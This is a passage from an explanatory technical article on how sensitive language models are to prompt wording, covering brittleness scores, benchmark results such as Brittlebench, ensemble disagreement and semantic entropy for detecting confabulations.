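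The two probability-based studies reach different conclusions about which models are sensitive. Qin and colleagues tested 50 open models and found that larger models and models with supervised fine-tuning (further training on example replies) were less sensitive. Chatterjee and colleagues found that neither size nor instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow instructions, reliably reduced sensitivity. The disagreement probably comes partly from the choice of variants. Qin and colleagues changed only the template. When Chatterjee and colleagues changed the template on MMLU, the instruction-tuned model was also less sensitive than its base version in three of the four pairs they tested, but their instruction-tuned models tended to do worse on spelling errors and paraphrases.

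### Splitting the variance

A model can average 50% accuracy because it answers half the questions correctly in any wording, or because its success on every question depends on the wording. An evaluator can distinguish these cases by splitting the variance of the scores (their average squared distance from the mean) into a part due to differences between questions and a part due to differences in wording.

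Let *pᵢ* be the share of variants of question *i* that the model gets right, and let *p* be its mean accuracy. Each mark's distance from the mean is the sum of two distances:

*Yᵢⱼ* − *p* = (*pᵢ* − *p*) + (*Yᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)

Squaring both sides gives two squares and a cross term. The cross term averages to zero, because within each question the distances *Yᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ* add up to zero. The average of (*Yᵢⱼ* − *pᵢ*)² within a question is *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*), as it is for any set of ones and zeros with mean *pᵢ*. If every question has the same number of variants, this leaves

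total variance = average of (*pᵢ* − *p*)² + average of *pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*)

The first average is the item part, which arises because some questions are harder for the model than others. The second is the prompt part, which arises because marks change between variants of the same question.

In the invented test, the values of *pᵢ* are 1, 0.8, 0.2 and 0, and *p* is 0.5. The item part is (0.25 + 0.09 + 0.09 + 0.25)/4 = 0.17. The prompt part is (0 + 0.16 + 0.16 + 0)/4 = 0.08. The two parts add up to 0.25, which equals *p*(1 − *p*), so 0.08/0.25 = 32% of the variance comes from differences between variants. *Brittlebench*, which applies this method to current models, calls this share the brittleness score, which runs from 0 to 1.

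The share can make a very good model look fragile. Suppose a model answers 95 questions correctly in all five variants and another five questions correctly in four of the five. It gets 495 of 500 answers right, and its prompt part is only 0.008, a tenth of that in the invented test. But its total variance is only 0.0099, so its brittleness score is 81%. The size of the prompt part should therefore appear next to the share. The prompt part also doesn't count changes from one wrong answer to another, so D's five different wrong answers add nothing to it.

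### Separating wording from chance

The model got C right in one variant out of five. One answer per variant is not enough to tell whether the longer context always leads it to the correct answer and the other variants never do, or whether it has a 20% chance of getting C right however the question is worded and happened to succeed once.

Let *qⱼ* be the probability that the model gets variant *j* right. The variance within the question then splits again:

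*pᵢ*(1 − *pᵢ*) = variance of *qⱼ* across variants + average of *qⱼ*(1 − *qⱼ*)

where *pᵢ* is now the average of the *qⱼ*. Under both explanations of C, the left side is 0.16. If the wording decides the answer, all 0.16 is in the first term, and if chance decides it, all 0.16 is in the second. Asking each variant ten times would separate them, since the model would either succeed ten times on one variant and never on the others, or succeed about twice on each. *Brittlebench* used one run per variant and therefore treats its prompt part as an upper bound on the effect of wording. A temperature of zero reduces the problem but may not remove it, particularly for models that the evaluator reaches through a company's servers.

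Repeated sampling also works for long answers that nobody has marked as right or wrong. In *Statistical Hypothesis Testing for Auditing Robustness in Language Models*, Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025) use a four-step statistical method to test whether a perturbation had an effect.

1. Sample *k* answers to the original prompt and *k* to the variant.
2. Use an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, to score the similarity of pairs of answers. One set of scores compares the original answers with each other, and the other compares original answers with variant answers.
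3. Measure the distance between the two sets of scores. Rauba and colleagues mainly use the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.
4. Shuffle all 2*k* answers, deal them into two new groups of *k* and measure the distance again. Repeat this *B* times.

If the perturbation has no effect, the answers to the original and perturbed prompts are interchangeable, so the real distance should be similar to the shuffled ones. The *p*-value is (1 + the number of shuffles with a distance at least as large as the real one)/(1 + *B*), where *B* is the total number of shuffles. A small *p*-value means that resampling alone would rarely produce such a large distance.

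In one case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models a healthcare question and then added an instruction to adopt a role, such as "Act as a doctor". They expected medical roles to leave the answers unchanged and other roles to alter them. The table gives the distances for four of the nine models, with an asterisk where the *p*-value was below 0.05.

| Role | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
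|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.20 | 0.41* |
| Nurse | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.24* |
| Medical practitioner | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.30* |
| Medical supervisor | 0.22 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 |
| Comedian | 0.32* | 0.24 | 0.36* | 0.23 |
| Robot from the future | 0.15 | 0.26* | 0.31* | 0.18 |
| Reviewer for an AI conference | 0.28* | 0.28* | 0.30* | 0.19 |
| Child | 0.27 | 0.33* | 0.19 | 0.14 |

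The distances for medical roles are mostly around 0.2 even where the test found no effect, because two finite samples never match perfectly. A distance of 0.22 therefore means little until the evaluator compares it with the distances computed after shuffling.

Rauba and colleagues conclude that smaller models are less robust than larger ones. Gemma's results support this, because its answers changed for three medical roles and for none of the others. But Llama 3.1 8B, also a small model, fitted the expected pattern better than GPT-4 did. Some of the results marked with asterisks may also be false positives. If no role has any effect, eight independent tests at the 5% level have a 34% chance of producing at least one false positive. Rauba and colleagues recommend dividing the threshold by the number of tests, which here gives 0.00625. The comedian result for GPT-4, with a *p*-value below 0.001,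 meets this threshold, but the reviewer result, reported only as below 0.01, might not.

The result also depends on the embedding model. When three other models replaced the usual one, all eight roles had a significant effect, including doctor. The distances for medical roles were still small, at 0.02 to 0.09, compared with 0.35 to 0.48 for the child role. A significant result means that the test detected some change, and only the distance shows how large it was. A non-significant result doesn't prove that the answers are stable. None of the eight roles had a significant effect in prompts of 800 or 900 tokens, which could mean that the answers were steadier or that the test was less able to detect a change.

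### Choosing a score for a decision

To compare models, an evaluator should give them the same questions and variants and sample each several times. Mean accuracy on the variants shows which model is right more often. The variation in answers due to the prompt, with sampling noise removed, shows which model depends less on wording. POSIX, a prompt sensitivity index, can add detail if output probabilities are available for every model.

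The comparison should also include changes that ought to alter the answer. In another case study, Rauba and colleagues asked models for advice on heart disease, changing both irrelevant details, such as the patient's name, and relevant ones, such as cholesterol. The best model depended on how often the user would tolerate different advice after an irrelevant change. Phi-3 detected more of the relevant changes than the other models if the limit was 1%, and Mistral 7B did if it was 5%.

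Someone deciding whether to accept a single answer needs a score for that question, because a brittleness score of 32% for the whole test doesn't show whether the answer to A is stable. Agreement rate and entropy both work here, since neither requires knowing the correct answer. But a few matching replies are weak evidence of stability. A model that gives its usual answer to only 80% of possible wordings still has about a one-in-three chance of giving it to all five wordings in a test. A stable answer may also be wrong, as the answer to C was in four of five variants.

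Worst-case accuracy is the natural measure when an evaluator wants a limit on the worst outcome, but it covers only the variants tested. Adding more can lower it but never raise it, so the measured figure is an upper limit on worst-case accuracy across all permitted variants. If the variants are a random sample of the wordings that users will type, the evaluator can also put an upper limit on how often the model fails on a question. With 95% confidence, five correct answers out of five rule out only failure rates above 45%, and ruling out rates above 5% takes about sixty correct answers in a row.

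## How sensitive current models are to wording

Older chat models could do well or badly on a task depending on the prompt's wording. *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (2026) cites a 2024 result in which Llama 2 70B, an open-weight Meta model from 2023, scored 45 points lower with its worst prompt than with its best. *Brittlebench*, which researchers mostly at Meta published in March 2026 and revised in October, tests whether better models still have this problem.

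The researchers chose two commercial models from 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5, and six open-weight models from the Llama and Qwen families. They ran Claude at temperature zero and GPT-5 with minimal internal reasoning. Six of the eight benchmarks are multiple-choice: MMLU, ARC and GPQA (academic subjects), MathQA, LogiQA and TruthfulQA. In the other two, the model must solve maths problems (GSM8K) or write working code (HumanEval).

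The 15 changes fall into four groups:

- Word-level changes add typing errors or extra spaces, drop small words such as "of", or split and merge words.
- Padding puts five spaces, quotation marks or line breaks at each end of the prompt.
- Augmentation adds a persona, an emotional phrase or an explanatory paraphrase.
- Paraphrasing changes the vocabulary, the sentence structure or both.

GPT-5's check of the variants, which 99.8% passed, covered only the multiple-choice benchmarks and the four word-level changes most likely to do damage.

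For each group, *Brittlebench* reports the model's largest drop from any single change. The table gives these drops in percentage points, averaged over the six multiple-choice benchmarks, for prompts without worked examples. The last column instead averages the published drops over all 15 changes.

| Model | Original accuracy (%) | Word-level | Padding | Augmentation | Paraphrasing | Average of the four | Average of all 15 |
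|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6 | 6.49 | 1.87 | 1.56 | 0.38 | 2.58 | 1.48 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0 | 9.32 | 0.77 | 4.75 | 5.66 | 5.13 | 4.07 |
| Qwen3 32B | 81.5 | 7.54 | 5.41 | 0.83 | 0.49 | 3.57 | 1.97 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5 | 8.50 | 16.47 | 0.95 | 0.60 | 6.63 | 2.44 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7 | 9.27 | 7.17 | 0.79 | 1.18 | 4.60 | 2.34 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4 | 7.49 | 6.65 | 1.88 | 0.88 | 4.23 | 2.59 |
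| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7 | 7.08 | 10.51 | 5.31 | −0.01 | 5.72 | 3.08 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5 | 9.42 | 21.61 | 14.78 | 0.00 | 11.45 | 4.73 |

Every model, including the large and commercial ones, lost at least six points to some word-level change. Paraphrases did little harm to any model except GPT-5, and they slightly helped the two Llama 3.1 models. The typing errors in the test are much denser than ordinary ones, so a typical user's slips should lower scores less than the table suggests.

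Averaging only the worst change in each group makes Llama 3.1 8B look more than twice as fragile as GPT-5, mainly because quotation marks and personas hurt its performance badly. The two models are less than a point apart when the average covers all 15 changes.

GPT-5's losses were oddly uniform, between 3.5 and 9.3 points under every change except padding. It lost 3.7 points even when the only difference was spaces around punctuation, a change that lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. The cause may be something else those runs had in common, such as how the model behaves with minimal reasoning. The results also vary widely between benchmarks. When the researchers resampled the six benchmarks, the 95% interval for GPT-5's paraphrasing drop ran from 0.7 to 12.4 points.

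### Changed rankings and combined changes

A single change to the prompt altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. For example, Qwen3 8B normally beats Qwen3 4B by about three points, but trails it by more than six when the prompt is enclosed in quotation marks. Someone choosing between the two on benchmark scores could pick a different model depending on whether the benchmark used those quotation marks.

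The 63% includes any change in order, even between two models that were almost tied. *Brittlebench* also reports Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical. With six models, swapping two neighbours lowers it to 0.94. The average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, equivalent to one or two such swaps, and 0.63 for line breaks, a much larger reordering. This analysis did not include GPT-5 or Claude.

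Real prompts often have more than one flaw, so the researchers also applied changes in pairs, though only to Qwen3 8B on MMLU. Scores fell by up to about 45 points, far more than with any single change. The order of the two changes affected the scores, and the second change rarely made up for the damage done by the first. Qwen3 8B is unusually sensitive to padding, so pairs of changes may affect other models less.

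Wording accounted for about half of the variance in most open-weight models' scores and more than a quarter in the commercial models'. The share also exceeded half on two benchmarks, MMLU and GPQA. The researchers attribute this to saturation, meaning that the models already have most of the knowledge these benchmarks test, so robustness to wording becomes the main difference between them. That is plausible for MMLU but less so for GPQA, whose graduate-level science questions are hard for most of these models. On hard questions, a model may give several options similar probabilities, so that a trivial change in wording is enough to change its answer.

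### Whether stability comes with accuracy

Ashury-Tahan, Gera and colleagues (2026) are more optimistic in *Robustness as an Emergent Property of Task Performance*. They point out that most robustness studies use difficult benchmarks, whereas people mostly deploy models on tasks the models do well. They claim that a model's answers become stable once it has mastered the task, so researchers may not need to pay as much attention to robustness in its own right.

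The study tested nine open-weight models on 100 questions from each of six datasets. The easiest was IMDB, where the task is to judge whether a film review is positive, and the hardest was GPQA. Each model answered every question 24 times, once for each combination of two paraphrases, two numbers of worked examples, three noise settings and two temperatures. A model counted as robust on a question only if all 24 answers matched, whether or not they were correct.

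Accuracy explained 92.4% of the variance in robustness across models and datasets. On IMDB, the models were right 95–97% of the time and gave the same answer to all 24 versions for 81–94% of the reviews. If a model with 97% accuracy made errors independently on each version, it would get all 24 right only 48% of the time. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues also analysed ToRR, an existing benchmark of questions about tables, and found a correlation of 0.91 between accuracy and robustness across its datasets.

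These figures are less decisive than they look. Beating the 48% baseline is easy because some questions are harder than others. A model that always gets the same three reviews out of 100 wrong and the rest right has 97% accuracy and perfect consistency. The 92.4% also comes largely from differences between datasets, since average accuracy ranges from 45% on GPQA to 97% on IMDB. Within a dataset, accuracy is a weaker guide to robustness. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b differed by one percentage point in accuracy, but the larger model was robust on 78% of questions and the smaller on 56%.

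A model can also be stable because it gets almost every question wrong. On FinQA, the part of ToRR that covers financial tables, Llama 3.1 8B had an accuracy of 4% and the highest robustness score of the 14 models. ToRR measures how much a model's marks vary across versions of a question, and a model that fails every version always gets the same mark.

Much of the apparent conflict between the two papers comes from how they score models. A model that gets 495 of 500 answers right can have a brittleness score of 81%, because its marks vary so little. But if its five mistakes fall on five different questions out of 100, Ashury-Tahan and colleagues would call it robust on the other 95. So on a benchmark where models make few mistakes, a model can have a high brittleness score and still give very stable answers.

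The accuracy drops in *Brittlebench* also give Ashury-Tahan and colleagues some support. Among the eight models, those with higher original accuracy tended to have smaller average drops, with a rank correlation of 0.67 (using the four-group average). But Qwen3 8B is as accurate as Claude Opus 4.5 and lost 6.63 points, compared with Claude's 2.58, so a particular model's accuracy isn't enough to tell how sensitive it is to wording.

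The two studies disagree more substantively about what the changes do. *Brittlebench* finds that some, such as typing errors and quotation marks, reliably lower accuracy. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues conclude that their changes act like arbitrary noise, because no choice of format explained more than about 0.5% of the variance in marks. But that share can correspond to a sizeable drop in accuracy. If a model is right 73% of the time, a noise setting that lowered its accuracy by seven points would explain only about 0.5% of the variance. The data from Ashury-Tahan and colleagues are therefore consistent with losses of the size that *Brittlebench* reports.

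When a model is deployed on a familiar task, high accuracy is good evidence that rewording won't change most of its answers, but it doesn't replace a test. Even on IMDB, at least one of the 24 answers differed for 6–19% of reviews. Ashury-Tahan and colleagues didn't test any closed models themselves, and they leave adversarial attacks to future work.

### Flaws in the model and artifacts of marking

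The title of *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) refers to two possible sources of measured sensitivity, the model and the evaluation. Rigid answer matching can create an artifact. If a grading program accepts answers only in a specified format, and rewording the prompt changes the format of the reply, the program marks the reply wrong even when a human reader would mark it correct.

*Brittlebench* instructs models to put their chosen letter inside a tag, and its software reads only what the tag contains, so it misses correct answers given elsewhere. With worked examples in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33% on the original questions, 13% when they had extra line breaks and 11% when they had quotation marks. The two lower scores are well below the 20–25% expected from guessing among four or five options, probably because the model often failed to produce a readable answer rather than because it chose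 the wrong one so often.

A second analysis in *Brittlebench* gives a rough idea of how much unreadable answers could contribute to a stronger model's drop in score. In the main results, typing errors, dropped words and extra spaces lowered Claude Opus 4.5's score by an average of 5.1 points. In a separate experiment on reasoning, which left out questions with answers the software could not read, the same kinds of change lowered it by 2.79 points. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the first gives each benchmark equal weight and the second appears to pool all the questions, which gives larger benchmarks more weight.

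On HumanEval, the variants are as much of a problem as the marking. Word-level changes cut Qwen3 32B's score from 37% to 1% and Llama 3.3 70B's from 48% to 2%, largely because the models copied the broken words into their code. For example, one model wrote "numbe r" where the program needed "number". HumanEval prompts contain code, where a stray space can change the task itself, and the check that variants preserved meaning did not cover this benchmark.

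Whether a formatting failure matters depends on how the answer will be used. Someone reading a chat reply won't care if the letter B is outside its tag, but a hospital program that files the model's answers automatically may lose that answer. The sensitivity is then a real problem, even if the answer was correct. Reporting unreadable answers separately from wrong ones would let each user decide which failures matter.

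### Whether step-by-step reasoning helps

*Brittlebench* tested whether reasoning before answering helps a model recover from awkward wording, and found only a small benefit for Claude Opus 4.5. Without chain-of-thought prompting, which asks a model to write out its reasoning, accuracy fell from 92.00% on the original questions to 89.21% on the altered ones. With it, accuracy was higher on both sets but still fell, from 93.02% to 90.64%. The drop shrank from 2.79 to 2.38 points, or about 15%.

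The researchers suggest that reasoning helps only when the altered question leaves the reasoning intact. They had GPT-5 rate the quality of each piece of reasoning from 0 to 100. Altering the questions lowered the average rating by about two points, and correct answers tended to have higher-rated reasoning. The link between ratings and correctness is partly circular, because GPT-5 saw the correct answer and may have marked down reasoning that led to a different one, despite instructions not to.

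Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, approach the question mathematically. They treat reasoning as a repeated calculation, in which each step combines the question with the result of the previous step. If δ is the change to the question and ε*ₖ* is the resulting difference after *K* steps, they derive the limit

‖ε*ₖ*‖ ≤ (*A*γᴷ + *C*(1 − γᴷ)/(1 − γ)) ‖δ‖

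Here γ is the largest fraction of a difference that can carry over from one step to the next, *C* is an upper bound on the difference the altered question adds at each step, and *A* is the largest first-step difference per unit of change. When γ is below 1, old differences fade, but the altered question can add new ones at every step. The expression in brackets therefore approaches *C*/(1 − γ) rather than zero.

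The formula establishes neither part of Wang and colleagues' conclusion that longer reasoning dampens the effect of a change but doesn't eliminate it. The upper limit on the effect shrinks with more steps only if *A* is greater than *C*/(1 − γ). But both wordings start from the same blank state, so by the paper's definitions *A* can't be greater than *C*, and the limit rises. With *A* = *C* = 1 and γ = 0.5, it is 1.5 after one step, 1.75 after two and close to 2 after many. An upper limit above zero also doesn't prove that any effect remains.

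Their experiments are more informative. They compared Llama 3.1 8B with a version that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, had trained to reason at length. The two models were almost equally accurate on GPQA, at 26.6% and 28.5%, but the spread of answers across prompts (normalised entropy, from 0 to 1) was 0.47 for the original model and 0.37 for the reasoning model. Such a small difference in accuracy is unlikely to explain the narrower spread, although the extra training may have changed more than the length of the reasoning.

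Reasoning doesn't always make models less sensitive to wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tests models that score a robot's behaviour against a written instruction. Reasoning made GPT-5.1's scores more robust to paraphrased instructions but Claude Sonnet 4.6's less robust. Larger models also tended to be more sensitive than smaller ones from the same family.

If odd wording leads a model to a wrong intermediate step, the final answer depends on whether the model corrects it. *Fragile Thoughts* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested this by giving 13 models the start of a solution to a GSM8K problem, either correct or altered, and asking them to finish it. The study left the questions unchanged and used 100 problems for each type of alteration.

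| Alteration to the partial solution | Average change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|
| An arithmetic error | −18.0 |
| A change of units | −8.6 |
| A false claim attributed to the problem's author | −2.8 |
| Missing steps | −2.2 |
| Irrelevant extra remarks | −0.4 |

Small models tended to carry a planted arithmetic error through to the end. The accuracy of Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, fell from 95% to 39%, while GPT-5.2's fell from 99% to 92% and Claude Sonnet 4.5's did not fall. In one problem, Gemini 3 Flash called the planted error a typo and recalculated the value. Strong models can often recover from a bad step, although they may spot a planted error in someone else's working more easily than their own misreading. The figure for units should be treated with caution because some questions don't specify a unit, so a correct answer in seconds may be marked wrong when the key is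 in minutes.

### What happens inside the model

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) offers an explanation based on hidden states, the lists of numbers that represent a text inside a model. Each of the model's layers turns one hidden state into the next, and the final hidden state determines the probability of every possible next token. If two wordings had the same final hidden state, they would produce the same probabilities.

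Suppose the original wording has hidden state *h*₀ at some layer, and a paraphrase has *h*₁. Let *P*(*y* | *h*) be the probability of the correct answer *y* given hidden state *h*. A first-order Taylor expansion, which treats a curve as a straight line near a given point, gives

log *P*(*y* | *h*₁) − log *P*(*y* | *h*₀) ≈ *g* · (*h*₁ − *h*₀)

where *g*, the gradient, describes how quickly the log probability changes as each number in *h*₀ changes. The size of the right-hand side can't exceed the length of *g* multiplied by the distance between the two hidden states. If the length is 0.05 and the distance is 4, the log probability changes by at most about 0.2, so an answer with a probability of 90% can't fall below roughly 74%. A small product guarantees similar behaviour, while a large one guarantees nothing.

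In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance between the representations of prompts with the same meaning grew from almost zero in the early layers to about 70 in the later ones. The gradient shrank, but the product of the two still grew. Liu and Chu contrast this with ResNet, an image classifier that moved images of the same class closer together through most of its layers. They conclude that language models push equivalent prompts apart and therefore have to learn each wording separately.

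The figures for ResNet and the language model are not directly comparable. Liu and Chu rescaled the image classifier's vectors to length 1, which limits the distance between them to 2, so the figure of 70 must come from vectors that they did not rescale. Some of the growth may occur only because the numbers inside a language model get larger from layer to layer. The straight-line approximation is also less reliable at a distance that large, because it works best for small differences.

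Liu and Chu also forced the difference between two prompts' hidden states to zero at a chosen layer, which consistently reduced sensitivity to wording. This confirms that wording affects the answer through the hidden states, but that result is close to inevitable, since the model has no other way to carry information from the prompt to the answer. The intervention doesn't explain why the states diverge.

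In Qwen1.5 4B, typing errors moved the hidden states furthest, followed by errors in spacing, capitals and punctuation, and then by paraphrases. Liu and Chu attribute this to tokenization, since a misspelt word can break into unfamiliar pieces, while a paraphrase that replaces a few words leaves most tokens unchanged. This matches the finding in *Brittlebench* that typing errors do more damage than paraphrases, even though a paraphrase may look like the bigger change to a human reader.

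In most of the models, the template also explained more of the variation in the correct token's raw score than the question did. This doesn't necessarily affect the answer, because a template that raises every option's score equally leaves the probabilities unchanged. All 11 models in the study had 4 billion parameters or fewer, so the explanation is still a hypothesis for much larger models.

### Models released since mid-2026

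Two papers from late 2026 include rewording tests with newer models, although neither measures whether answers are correct. *AlienBench* (2026), published in November, asks models to invent a creature from another planet and scores how novel it is. Four models gave ten replies to each of five rewordings, with these average scores:

| Model | Original wording | Lowest after rewording | Highest after rewording |
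|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.26 | 3.80 | 6.57 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 3.07 | 2.13 | 5.07 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 2.16 | 1.80 | 3.43 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.20 | 3.80 | 5.40 |

Some of this spread must be chance, since there were only ten replies per wording. But chance is less likely to explain why one rewording, which used "picture", "organism" and "a planet other than Earth", raised all four models' scores by at least a point. Claude ranked first with the original wording and third with one that said the creature had "evolved" on its planet. The task has no correct answer, so a hint like "evolved" may reasonably change what a model writes, and these shifts are not necessarily faults.

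*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (October 2026) found that rewording prompts caused no statistically reliable change in the share of decisions that put the subject first for any of four models. Gemini 3.8 Flash rewrote 285 prompts, and two other models approved 262 of the rewrites. The share can stay the same even if individual decisions change in opposite directions, and the paper limits its conclusion to the rewrites it tested.

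## How an ensemble is built and its disagreement read

An ensemble keeps the wording of the question fixed and varies what produces the answer. The meaning of a disagreement depends on how the members differ, which can range from a single random draw to being built by different companies with different data and training methods.

### What varies between the members

Deep ensembles, which Balaji Lakshminarayanan and colleagues proposed in 2017, consist of separately trained networks with the same design and training data but different random seeds. The seeds set the starting weights and often the order of the training examples. The networks should agree when the data determine the answer but may differ when they don't, so disagreement points to answers that depended on chance during training. Disagreement can't reveal a fault in the data or the design, because every network has the same fault.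 If the training text repeatedly and wrongly named Alan Bean as the third person on the Moon, all the networks would probably answer Bean.

Training several large language models is expensive, so researchers often make an ensemble's members from a single network. One way is dropout, which switches off some of the network's units at random. Developers normally use it only during training, but Yarin Gal and Zoubin Ghahramani proposed in 2016 leaving it on when the model answers, so that each answer comes from a slightly different network. Another way is to freeze the network and train several adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust its behaviour. Disagreement among these members shows how easily a small change to the network would alter the answer. It is a poor guide to how a newly trained network would answer, because the members share nearly everything the original network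 has learned.

Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026), in *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, measured how much this sharing reduces disagreement. They trained small models that predict text one character at a time and compared pairs trained separately with pairs that shared the early part of their training. Sharing a fraction *f* of the training removed a fraction of roughly 0.857 × *f*^0.445 of the disagreement, or about 63% when half of the training was shared.

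Using adapters reduces disagreement even further. When the researchers took a model 62.5% of the way through training and added adapters, pairs of adapters disagreed only a quarter to half as much as pairs of copies trained in full from that point. By the formula, that leaves roughly 8–15% of the disagreement between separately trained models. Agreement between adapters is therefore weak evidence that another training run would give the same answer. The researchers also tried rewarding members for differing from each other, but the extra disagreement came mostly from making each member worse.

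The easiest ensemble to build is a set of repeated samples from one model. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency in 2022 to improve reasoning by sampling several solutions to a problem and keeping the most common final answer. Evaluators now also use the agreement among the samples as a measure of confidence. All the samples come from one output distribution, so their disagreement shows only how much the model's answers vary. If a model gives the same wrong answer 95% of the time, more samples will give a more precise estimate of that rate but won't show that the answer is wrong.

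Models from different developers differ in their data, design and later training, so their disagreement can expose a mistake that only one of them makes, though not one they all share. This disagreement is harder to interpret than disagreement between copies, since a model may disagree because it is weaker than the others or was trained on more recent text. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues point out that combining models of unequal ability can improve on the average member without improving on the best one.

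### Splitting the uncertainty in two

If an evaluator has each member's probabilities, a standard formula separates the members' own indecision from the disagreement between them. Let *pₛ* be the probabilities that member *s* gives to the possible answers, and let *p̄* be the average over all *S* members. Then

*H*(*p̄*) = (1/*S*) Σ*ₛ* *H*(*pₛ*) + (1/*S*) Σ*ₛ* KL(*pₛ* ‖ *p̄*)

where *H* is entropy. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the sum over answers *y* of *pₛ*(*y*) ln(*pₛ*(*y*)/*p̄*(*y*)), which is zero when the two distributions are identical. Writing the logarithm of the ratio as a difference gives

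KL(*pₛ* ‖ *p̄*) = −*H*(*pₛ*) − Σ*ᵧ* *pₛ*(*y*) ln *p̄*(*y*)

Averaging over the members turns the *pₛ* in the last sum into *p̄*, so the sum becomes *H*(*p̄*), and the formula follows.

The average divergence is also the mutual information between the answer and the member, which measures how much you learn about which member gave an answer by seeing it. Suppose an ensemble has two members, one certain that 3691 is prime and the other certain that it isn't. Their average prediction is 50% yes and 50% no, with an entropy of ln 2, or 0.69. Each member's own entropy is zero, so all 0.69 is mutual information. Seeing the answer is enough to identify the member, because only the first would say "yes". The table compares this with other possibilities.

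| Member 1 (yes/no) | Member 2 (yes/no) | Entropy of the average | Average entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 0% / 100% | 0.69 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 90% / 10% | 10% / 90% | 0.69 | 0.33 | 0.37 |
| 50% / 50% | 50% / 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| 100% / 0% | 100% / 0% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average prediction is the same in the top three rows, so it can't distinguish two confident members that contradict each other from two that are both uncertain. Treating repeated samples from one model as members always gives zero mutual information, because every member has the same probabilities.

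Mutual information can't exceed ln *S*, where *S* is the number of ensemble members. This limit is 0.69 for two members and 1.61 for five, so a raw value is hard to interpret without knowing the ensemble's size. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues multiply such measures by *S*/(*S* − 1) to make ensembles of different sizes comparable. The correction is approximate and works best when the members' predictions are close together.

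Researchers often call the average entropy aleatoric uncertainty and the mutual information epistemic uncertainty. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues object that the average entropy also includes ignorance that the members share. If five small models each assign 50% probability to Pete Conrad and 50% to Alan Bean as the third person on the Moon, the mutual information is zero. All of their uncertainty then counts as aleatoric, even though the question has a settled answer that a better model would give.

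They therefore divide a member's avoidable error differently, into the part that disappears when the members' predictions are pooled, which is their measure of disagreement, and the part that remains. Across several families of language models, a tenfold increase in size reduced disagreement by about 17–37% and the remaining part by about 32–53%. The remaining part fell faster in every family, so disagreement made up a growing share of the avoidable error as models grew. The size of that share is uncertain because it depends on how inherently unpredictable text is, which nobody can measure directly. The study looked at predictions of the next piece of text, so the pattern may not hold for complete answers to questions.

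### From wordings to meanings

Written answers can have the same meaning but different wording. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, therefore group answers by meaning before calculating the entropy. Their method, which builds on a 2023 paper by three of the same researchers, has three steps.

1. Sample several answers from one model. The researchers used ten answers at temperature 1.
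2. Group the answers by meaning. A language model judges whether each new answer entails the first answer in an existing group, and the reverse. If both hold, the answer joins that group, and if it matches no group, it starts a new one. The judge needs to have the question as well, since the single word "Paris" entails nothing without it.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups. A group's share is the total probability of the answers in it or, if the model's probabilities are unavailable, the fraction of the samples that fall in it.

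Suppose a model answers the Moon question ten times. Seven answers name Conrad in various wordings, two name Bean and one names Alan Shepard. The entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

Entropy computed with natural logarithms is in nats. If all ten wordings differed and the evaluator didn't group them, the entropy would be ln 10, or 2.30 nats, the same as for ten unrelated answers.

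If the model names Bean all ten times, there is one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is −1 × ln 1 = 0. The entropy would also be 0 if all ten answers were correct.

Farquhar and colleagues designed their method for confabulations, which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily from one sample to the next. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib might sometimes give the correct mutation, KRAS G12C, and sometimes G12D. They say the method is unsuited to errors that a model has learned from its training data and repeats consistently.

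The researchers tested semantic entropy on five sets of questions with six open-weight models, drawn from Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral 7B. They withheld the passages that came with some of the questions so that the models would make enough mistakes to study. They measured how well entropy separated right answers from wrong ones using AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher uncertainty score than a randomly chosen right one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Semantic entropy averaged 0.79, compared with 0.69 for entropy without grouping answers by meaning. This suggests that many of these models' mistakes were confabulations, although the proportion may differ in newer models.

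The grouping can also cause a false alarm. The researchers asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, and some answers were 1998 while others were 1 October 1998. The year doesn't entail the exact date, so the method put them in separate groups and flagged a correct answer as a likely confabulation.

Two versions of a longer text may differ simply because they cover different facts, so Farquhar and colleagues tested claims individually. They extracted 150 claims from biographies that GPT-4 had written of 21 people and generated questions that each claim would answer. They then sampled three new answers to each question and calculated the semantic entropy of those answers together with the original claim. This identified false claims better than asking GPT-4 whether each claim was likely to be true.

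### Comparing a model with its peers

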